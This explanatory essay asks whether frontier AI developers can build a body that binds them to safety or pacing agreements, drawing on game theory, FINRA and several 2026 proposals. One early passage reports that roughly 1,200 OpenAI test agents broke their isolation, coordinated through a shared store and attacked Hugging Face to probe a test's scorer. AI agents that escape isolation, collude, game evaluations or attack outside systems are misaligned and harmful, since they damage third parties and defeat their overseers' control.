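# Whether AI Developers Can Form a Body That Negotiates and Enforces Agreements

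## What a group needs before it can bind AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers said they would slow down, or accept common safety rules, if their rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expected to slow or temporarily pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. For such offers to become an agreement, somebody must be able to speak for the developers, commit them, and act against a company that breaks its word.

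A developers' body is any organisation, whatever its legal form, through which AI developers make common rules or commitments. A commitment is binding if someone else would penalise a member for dropping it, so a signature or press release alone is not enough. The most ambitious agreement such a body might oversee is a pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they raise the capabilities of their models. People disagree about whether such a body could exist and whether it should.

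### The developers and the events of 2026

In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest public models, and the lead moves between them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported one such change, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, also compete near the top. Chinese developers are some months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the same index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. China has more developers, however. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.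 Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter the models.

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, was one of two developments that made the question of an agreement urgent that year, because it speeds up development. Anthropic reported that by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thought this figure overstated the productivity gain. It added that no system could yet design its own successor without human help. In July, about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies, as counted by Anthropic co-founder Clark, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

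The other was a break-in that happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR's account has gaps because OpenAI set the dates and questions it could examine, and because METR gave much of the reading to AI agents that it called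 often unreliable. An agreement that covered only released models would not have applied to the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down because of recursive self-improvement and the break-in. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX publicly agreed with him within a day.

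### Why a careful developer may still race

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. Why would a company whose managers want to be careful wait for the others?

AI companies are usually said to face a collective action problem. All of them would do better if all held back, yet each expects to do better by not holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this analysis to AI companies. Careful development takes time and money, because a company has to test its models, study how people might misuse them, and sometimes abandon one. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that does less of this work gets ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to do less too. They all end up in about the same positions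 as before, but with more dangerous systems.

The table shows the problem for two companies. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. If A holds back, it can expect 3*p*, since it gets nothing when B races. If A races, it can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so A may trust B completely and still race. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 each would have got if both had held back.

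Suppose a company that races has a probability *q* of being caught and fined *F*. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 1 − *qF*, so holding back is the better choice when *qF* exceeds 1. Inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches for a fine of 2 to work, but only more than one in ten for a fine of 10. If either *q* or *F* is zero, racing is still the better choice.

If each company instead prefers joint restraint to being the only one to race, the 3s and the 4s in the table swap places. Holding back is then worth 4*p* and racing 2*p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt and the earlier one a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, good evidence about what the rival is doing can be enough to sustain restraint without fines.

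Anthropic says in an essay that it would slow down if others verifiably did. It is in effect claiming the preferences of a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. But the same essay calls the incentive to quietly break an agreement while others keep it "enormous", because a company that continues while others pause could inherit the lead. That is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting even if the others cooperate. Much of the argument over a developers' body depends on which game the companies are in, and on whether a company that sincerely prefers joint restraint today would still prefer it after seeing a chance to get far ahead.

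Askell and colleagues name five things that push a company towards restraint: confidence that its rival will reciprocate, a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss if the rival doesn't reciprocate, a smaller gain from defecting, and a worse result if everybody races. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But defection is more tempting when rivals are close, as the leading developers are in 2026. Very rapid progress also makes the race more like a game played only once, which is one reason recursive self-improvement worries people who want an agreement. The analysis assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not hold, and a smaller advantage would give companies less reason to race.

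The public should not want companies to solve every collective action problem. In a price war, for example, the companies would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers would be worse off. Competition law exists partly to prevent companies from agreeing to stop.

### Four conditions

A developers' body must include the companies that matter and have a mandate from each member. It also needs a way to settle disagreements and a way to detect and punish breaches. Suppose, for example, that five companies agree that no AI system may run experiments on its own successor until outside testers have approved the safeguards.

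The group needs to include any company that could undo the others' restraint by carrying on. If five frontier companies join and a sixth stays out, the sixth becomes a free rider, a developer that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. It catches up while the five wait for their testers, and before long one of the five reconsiders whether to keep waiting. Meta could be such a holdout, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) noted. By Anthropic's own account, a meaningful pause requires well-resourced developers in several countries, which would be harder to bring together than five companies in one country.

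A mandate is the authority a member gives its representative to make commitments on its behalf, and the limits of that authority. Suppose the head of safety at one company accepts the rule at a meeting. Three months later the board, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, decides that she had no power to delay a product and lets the experiments go ahead. The other four have lost three months, even though nobody lied. The commercial pressure in this example is real. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential papers for a stock market listing.

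Even members who mean to keep the rule will disagree about what it covers. If a model proposes an experiment, writes the code and runs it overnight, and an engineer approves the result in the morning, the company may say the system isn't running experiments on its successor while a rival says it is. If nobody has the authority to decide, each company follows its own reading, and those that read the rule strictly fall behind those that read it loosely. Askell and colleagues warn that an ambiguous agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. Anthropic holds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

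Verification lets the parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Without it, one of the five companies can rent a data centre abroad and run the forbidden experiments there, and the rest find out only when the product appears. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that his company had begun working with some. But detecting a breach does not punish it. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. In the sum above, an evaluator raises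 *q* but leaves *F* unchanged. That would be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the five companies would still cheat, and each would see the others doing it.

### What different organisations can make a company do

De Neufville (2022), in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, divides proposed solutions to collective action problems in AI into three groups: government regulation, private markets, and self-organisation by the community concerned. A developers' body is a form of self-organisation, but it can also draw on a government's power to enforce rules. How much it relies on that power depends on what kind of organisation it is.

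| Organisation | Whom it can reach | What a company risks by disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Companies that choose to join | Loss of membership |
| Standards body | Companies that choose to adopt its standards | Usually nothing, unless a law or a customer's contract requires the standard |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its members, which in some industries means every firm that wants to do business | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with more effect where a government agency stands behind them |
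| Regulator | Every company under its jurisdiction, willing or not | Fines, orders and sometimes loss of a licence, which courts will enforce |
| Treaty organisation | The states that joined the treaty | Nothing directly; each state has to act through its own law |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it, despite its name, as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA can put a broker out of business because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises its work. The AI companies intend to start theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's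 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company that left such a body would lose its seat and some reputation but could keep training models. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments that six US companies signed in September 2026, not an organisation.

### Three views

Some people think the leading developers can build the body themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this view in September when he said, as ABC News reported, that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. On this view, the main companies already want joint restraint but lack an institution that would let them rely on one another.

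Others hold that only governments can bind developers, since only a government can compel a company that refuses to join. For this reason, Amodei has called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, so one person can support voluntary standards now and regulation later.

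The remaining critics would not give developers such a body. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be permitted to police itself, and notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently leading it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts rules that established companies can afford and new ones cannot. Karpf objects that no government penalty backs private monitors, but The American Conservative sees regulation itself as one of the things that benefit incumbents.

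Those who would rely on the companies and those who would rely on the state disagree about how severely developers can penalize one another and how much damage an outsider can do to an agreement. Critics object that the payoff table includes only the companies, although customers, start-ups and the public would also have to live with whatever the companies agreed. Price-fixing also serves all its members, but it harms their customers. The critics disagree with everyone else about whether a joint limit on the pace of AI would work more like a safety rule or more like price-fixing.

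## The case that leading developers can build the body themselves

The case for self-organisation starts with the small number of frontier developers. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to advance it. In a large group, he argued, each member's share of the benefit is too small to justify contributing, and nobody notices who has failed to contribute. Small groups are more likely to cooperate because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others can more easily see who hasn't contributed.

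Suppose a shared testing institute costs 100 and is worth 600 to an industry. If the industry has three equal firms, each gains 200, so any one of them would rather pay the full cost than go without. If it has thirty, each gains 20 and none would pay alone. Olson also described groups in between, which may succeed if they organise. With eight firms, each gains 75, which is less than the full cost, but two could profitably split it, and eight firms can easily keep track of who has contributed.

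The frontier seems to consist of only five companies, three leading and two close behind. Five companies form ten pairs of rivals to monitor each other, while thirty would form 435. Many of the five companies' leaders have also known each other for years. Kahn (2026) notes in *A FINRA for AI?* that Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis.

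Olson also drew a less encouraging distinction, between companies that lobby for a tax cut and companies that restrict output to raise prices. The lobbying companies welcome every new ally, since sharing the cut costs them nothing. The companies restricting output need nearly everyone to take part, because a firm outside the agreement can sell more at the higher price, so the last firm to join can demand a lot in return. A testing institute is like the tax cut, but a pause in AI development is much more like the restricted output, so Olson's argument supports a body that shares tests more strongly than it supports one that sets the pace of development.

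People who favour self-organisation also point to expertise. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that only insiders know exactly how a company built its system, so regulators will always be behind. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said much the same of Congress, according to Scripps News. He wanted the companies to work out standards with the government immediately, though he saw no consensus among them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, had meanwhile lost its director after about three months.

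### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers have had an organisation of their own since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), they said it would advance safety research, develop evaluations and benchmarks, and build a public library of solutions. They planned for an executive board to run it and an outside advisory board to help set its priorities.

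The Frontier Model Forum hired an executive director, and its founders announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, as the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes. The same announcement describes a first paper the Forum published on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Amazon and Meta joined later. So direct competitors founded an organisation, paid for it and admitted two more rivals without a law.

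None of this required a member to give up anything it wanted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help people share information. The mandates do not include delaying a member's release or fining a member. The Forum sets its conditions at admission, when a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and has a proven commitment to safety, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The Forum may have been easy to join because it asks so little of its members. Meta belongs to it, although Meta's chief executive opposes the stronger body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan.

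### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis made a much more demanding proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which asked the United States to establish a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The government would supervise the body, and the industry would provide most of its funding. It would need a large budget to hire world-class researchers and obtain enough computing power to test the biggest models.

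The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was open-weight. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below it would be exempt. Developers would give the body their frontier-class models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. At first they would consult developers about the tests, but in time they would write their own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass.

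All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis added that if matters became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. It would then oversee a pacing agreement, but he discussed the idea in only half a sentence and did not say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary.

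In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis addressed the worry that the industry would be judging its own work. He described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

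Altman called the plan thoughtful, Musk called it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. This praise didn't commit anyone to anything, but the companies also had a selfish reason to want a settled procedure. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Even a company that cares little about safety may well prefer strict rules it can plan around to interventions like these.

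Still, in July none of the three companies' leaders was proposing that developers do this alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, and Altman wanted an international forum under American leadership. Hassabis gave industry the largest role of the three but still wanted federal oversight.

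### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The purely private version came later, largely because the public one had stalled. Hassabis's essay prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the talks told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that they would continue with or without the Trump administration. The talks were already under way when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic. By 24 September, the planned body had the provisional name SAFA.

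The White House had drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李's fuller account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. Self-regulation was therefore the companies' second choice, and the government had in effect asked them to try it.

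As planned, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out what companies must do to honour the voluntary commitments they have already made. This last task may matter more than it sounds, because vague commitments are easy to meet. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests, but they haven't settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

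The people under discussion to lead it come from both parties and include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while according to 李 some people on the list had not yet been formally approached. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, the group that investigated the July break-in, and Paul Christiano. Both know the field well, but Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives critics an obvious reason to question his independence.

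The plan differs from Hassabis's in most of the places where his had force.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal oversight from the start | None planned |
| Testing | The body tests models, working with federal agencies | Supports outside testers; its own testing undecided |
| If a model fails | At first nothing; later, no deployment in the US | Not set out |
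| Slowing development | Could coordinate a slowdown | Not among the reported functions |
| Who must take part | Eventually every developer of a frontier-class model sold in the US | Membership rules undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |

SAFA still appears to be a plan, although some accounts describe it as if it already existed. According to The Information, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and by early December there was no public sign that they had. On 3 December the White House agreed deadlines with the six signatories of the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines, which all concern a company's own auditor, internal controls or board committee, and not a shared body. However, the companies now need outside auditors by the end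 of the year, and certifying auditors is one of the jobs planned for SAFA.

### Anthropic's offer to pause

Nothing in SAFA's reported plans would limit the pace of development. The clearest offer on pace came from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, in the June essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing so that society and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, could keep up (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Quartz (2026) described the proposed mechanism as one that leading developers and governments would use together. Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industry-wide pause, which is more than Anthropic had asked for, and noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was about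 to go public.

Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did. This is weaker than a promise, and it isn't binding because nobody could penalise the company for changing its mind. In a stag hunt, such a public statement can still be useful because it gives rivals some reason to trust Anthropic, which would face some embarrassment if it backed out.

The essay's requirement that an agreement specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates is hard to meet, as Anthropic's data show. Suppose the companies agree to pause when AI models choose research directions better than people do. Anthropic tested something close to this. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. In April 2026, its best model made a better suggestion than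 the researchers' choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. One company could say this result triggers the pause. Another could reply that Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, and that the judge was another Claude model.

The condition for ending a pause raises the same difficulty. The companies might agree to resume once they know how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, since people may soon be in the weaker model's position. Anthropic published an experiment on this problem in April. It scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. A company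 eager to resume could call the problem nearly solved. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy, and a more cautious company would want to wait for one that did.

Both disputes need a referee whom all the companies accept and none of them employs. This is perhaps the best argument for founding a body like SAFA before anyone needs a ruling. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it would keep working with others on the systems a credible slowdown would need, and would bring policymakers and researchers together to discuss verification. Anthropic did not propose a referee or write the terms itself.

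### Why developers may bargain better than their successors

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues against waiting for more capable AI systems to work out the terms, even if developers find it hard to agree. Its concern, which is separate from racing, is that powerful AI systems from different developers might fail to reach a bargain and end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off. Making each system faithful to its developer would not prevent this. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they nearly fought one during the Cuban missile crisis.

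More intelligent systems could still fail to agree, because they may have learned different ideas of a fair division or hold different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. Two such systems could try to agree on a rule for settling these differences, but any rule will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule as well.

Present-day developers have an advantage in reaching agreement because they know less about whom its terms will favour. Suppose two companies must choose between standards A and B, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. One standard will be worth 3 to the first company and 2 to the second, and the other standard the reverse. If the first company puts a probability *r* on A being the one that favours it, A is worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + *r*, and B is worth 3 − *r*. A company that is certain A favours it expects to gain a point by getting A instead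 of B. A company that thinks the chances are even expects 2.5 from either standard, so it will accept whichever one the other side suggests. AI systems that could foresee the consequences exactly would know which standard favoured them, and would again have a reason to disagree.

The paper also argues that people tend to fear losses more than they value gains, which should make human negotiators care more about avoiding a disaster than winning the larger share. It adds that negotiators who cannot identify the best possible deal are more likely to settle for an acceptable one.

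This may not fully carry over to a pacing agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself thinks success is far from assured. In its model, if one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to what it chooses, but in a close race, like the one in 2026, all of them choose at once and may fail to coordinate. The model also assumes that no company gains by departing from an agreement once it is made, much as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road. But a company that ignores a pause might gain a great deal. Developers also lack the kind of ignorance that would help, because everybody knows who is ahead on the day a pause begins.

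The argument fits SAFA's early work better. Few companies can know today whether a particular format for incident reports will favour them in three years, so they have little reason to fight over it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that agreements on smaller matters can build the trust and procedures that larger ones need. It suggests too that a standing forum lets negotiators combine issues, so a company that loses on one can gain on another. Someone who thinks developers can build the body themselves can therefore accept that SAFA will start with matters like reporting formats and still hope that this leads to a pacing agreement.

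### What the companies would have to show

The best evidence for this view would be a member complying with a ruling that harmed its business. For example, SAFA's auditors might find a serious fault in a member's new model a week before launch, and the member might delay the release for two months without its rivals using the time to take its customers. The Forum's record includes no such test. Until SAFA has passed one, its members' willingness to join can be explained equally well by their expecting to give up little.

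A company that refused the ruling would also have to face a penalty, and without a government, the most likely one is losing its certification. If banks and hospitals would not buy a model without a certificate from a SAFA auditor, losing it would be expensive. Even then, a company that thought it was about to pull far ahead might value the lead more than the certificate, unless the race is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating as long as the others do.

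Olson's point about restricted output implies that a pause would also require nearly every company able to exploit the others' restraint to join. Competition law would have to allow the companies to make such an agreement.

A more modest version of the view is closer to what Hassabis proposed. The developers' body would produce tests that work and the government would then make them compulsory, so the body would not need to bind anyone for long. Kahn reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way, but wanted a clear and precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. SAFA's reported plans contain no such step, and the executive order that might have supplied one was never issued.

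## The case that only governments can bind developers

A company that dislikes a private body's ruling can resign, or ignore the ruling and let the other members expel it. Either way it keeps its engineers, computers and models, and can continue training new models. A law, by contrast, applies even to companies that never agreed to it. In July 2025, for example, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act covered Meta anyway, so the company still had to show in some other way that it was complying.

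The threat of losing a certificate that customers require would not deter every developer either, because a developer can profit from a model it never sells. A developer that uses a model mainly to help build the next one can keep it in-house for a year without needing any customer's approval. An agreement on recursive self-improvement would have to control this internal use.

In the two-company example, restraint depended partly on *F*, the fine for a company caught racing. A private body can set *F* only for its members, who can escape it by leaving, while a legislature can set it for every company in its territory. The legislature would also have few companies to watch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, put the number of US firms producing frontier systems at five to ten.

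### Amodei's three steps

Some of the people such a law would bind have asked for one. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the July break-in could take over the internet.

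His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need legal help from the government. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

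Governments therefore have a part in every step. Amodei calls regulation the most effective method because of free riders. A law, he wrote in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He had already moved in this direction in June, when Anthropic published a framework that would make outside testing compulsory and let a government agency block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework, which resembles the way aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still called a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

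The other chief executives agreed with the September essay to different degrees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. His version would not slow the race inside the companies. Hassabis had already allowed for a coordinated slowdown in his July proposal.

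Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but wrote that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive who would accept a legal limit on every company may be unable to justify the same limit to shareholders when it applies only to his own.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's proposal and SAFA, gets its power over brokers almost entirely from federal law. It looks like evidence that an industry can police itself because it is a private, non-profit corporation and the brokerage industry pays for it.

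That power starts with membership. Congress first provided for associations of this kind in 1938. Membership was optional, but the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Most firms have had to join since 1983. FINRA writes rules for these firms, but it must submit them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises securities markets. The SEC publishes most proposed rules for comment and decides whether to approve them. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

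FINRA inspects its members and demands their records. If it finds a breach, it can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and an expelled firm generally loses the right to do business with the public. The fines can be large, such as the $57 million FINRA imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Firms that want to stay in business pay because they could otherwise be expelled. FINRA depends on that threat because it cannot sue to collect a fine, as a federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011). The firm in that case had already lost its membership, so the threat no longer gave it a reason to pay.

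A firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The Constitution may require the SEC's review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body that used this power without government supervision was probably violating the Constitution.

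Without a statute, an AI body could copy some of FINRA's powers. It could write rules, inspect companies that consented, and hold hearings. It could also put fines in its membership contract and ask members to deposit money in advance to cover them. But it could not make a company join, and no public agency would approve its rules or hear appeals. It would also lack the ability to end a member's business by expelling it, which makes FINRA's other powers effective. Expulsion has that effect on brokers only because they need legal permission to trade, and no US law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. Even a law that made every developer join SAFA would achieve little if an expelled developer could keep training models.

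### The Treasury plan

The first proposal to supply some of the missing authority came from inside the Trump administration. In July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan would let banks and technology companies set safety standards jointly. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted an end to improvised interventions such as the June order that froze Anthropic's models. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

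杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, noted that it was unclear what the new body would test and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such design choices would determine whether such a regulator worked. Compulsory membership is probably the most important of these choices, and the administration could not have imposed it alone. The securities laws that require brokers to join FINRA do not cover AI models, so Congress would have had to pass a new law.

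### The FRONTIER Act

Such a bill is before Congress, although it would not create a body like FINRA. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives larger developers more duties. Each tier in the table also has the duties of the tiers listed above it, and the money thresholds cover the preceding three years.

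| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million a day |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with the Commerce Department; publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire a yearly auditor | $1 million a day; $10,000 a day for failing to register |
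| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier | $1 million a day |

Registration comes close to compulsory membership, since a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without it. The company registers by filing its details and paying a fee, but registration is not a licence, because the bill gives officials no power to revoke it for bad behaviour.

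The verifier, a private organisation independent of the AI industry, would do most of the supervising. It would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally. If the verifier recommended repairs, the developer would have 14 days to describe its plan, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was enough.

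The bill would fine a company for shutting the verifier out or skipping this exchange. It does not set a fine for declining to follow the verifier's advice, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when repairs become compulsory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

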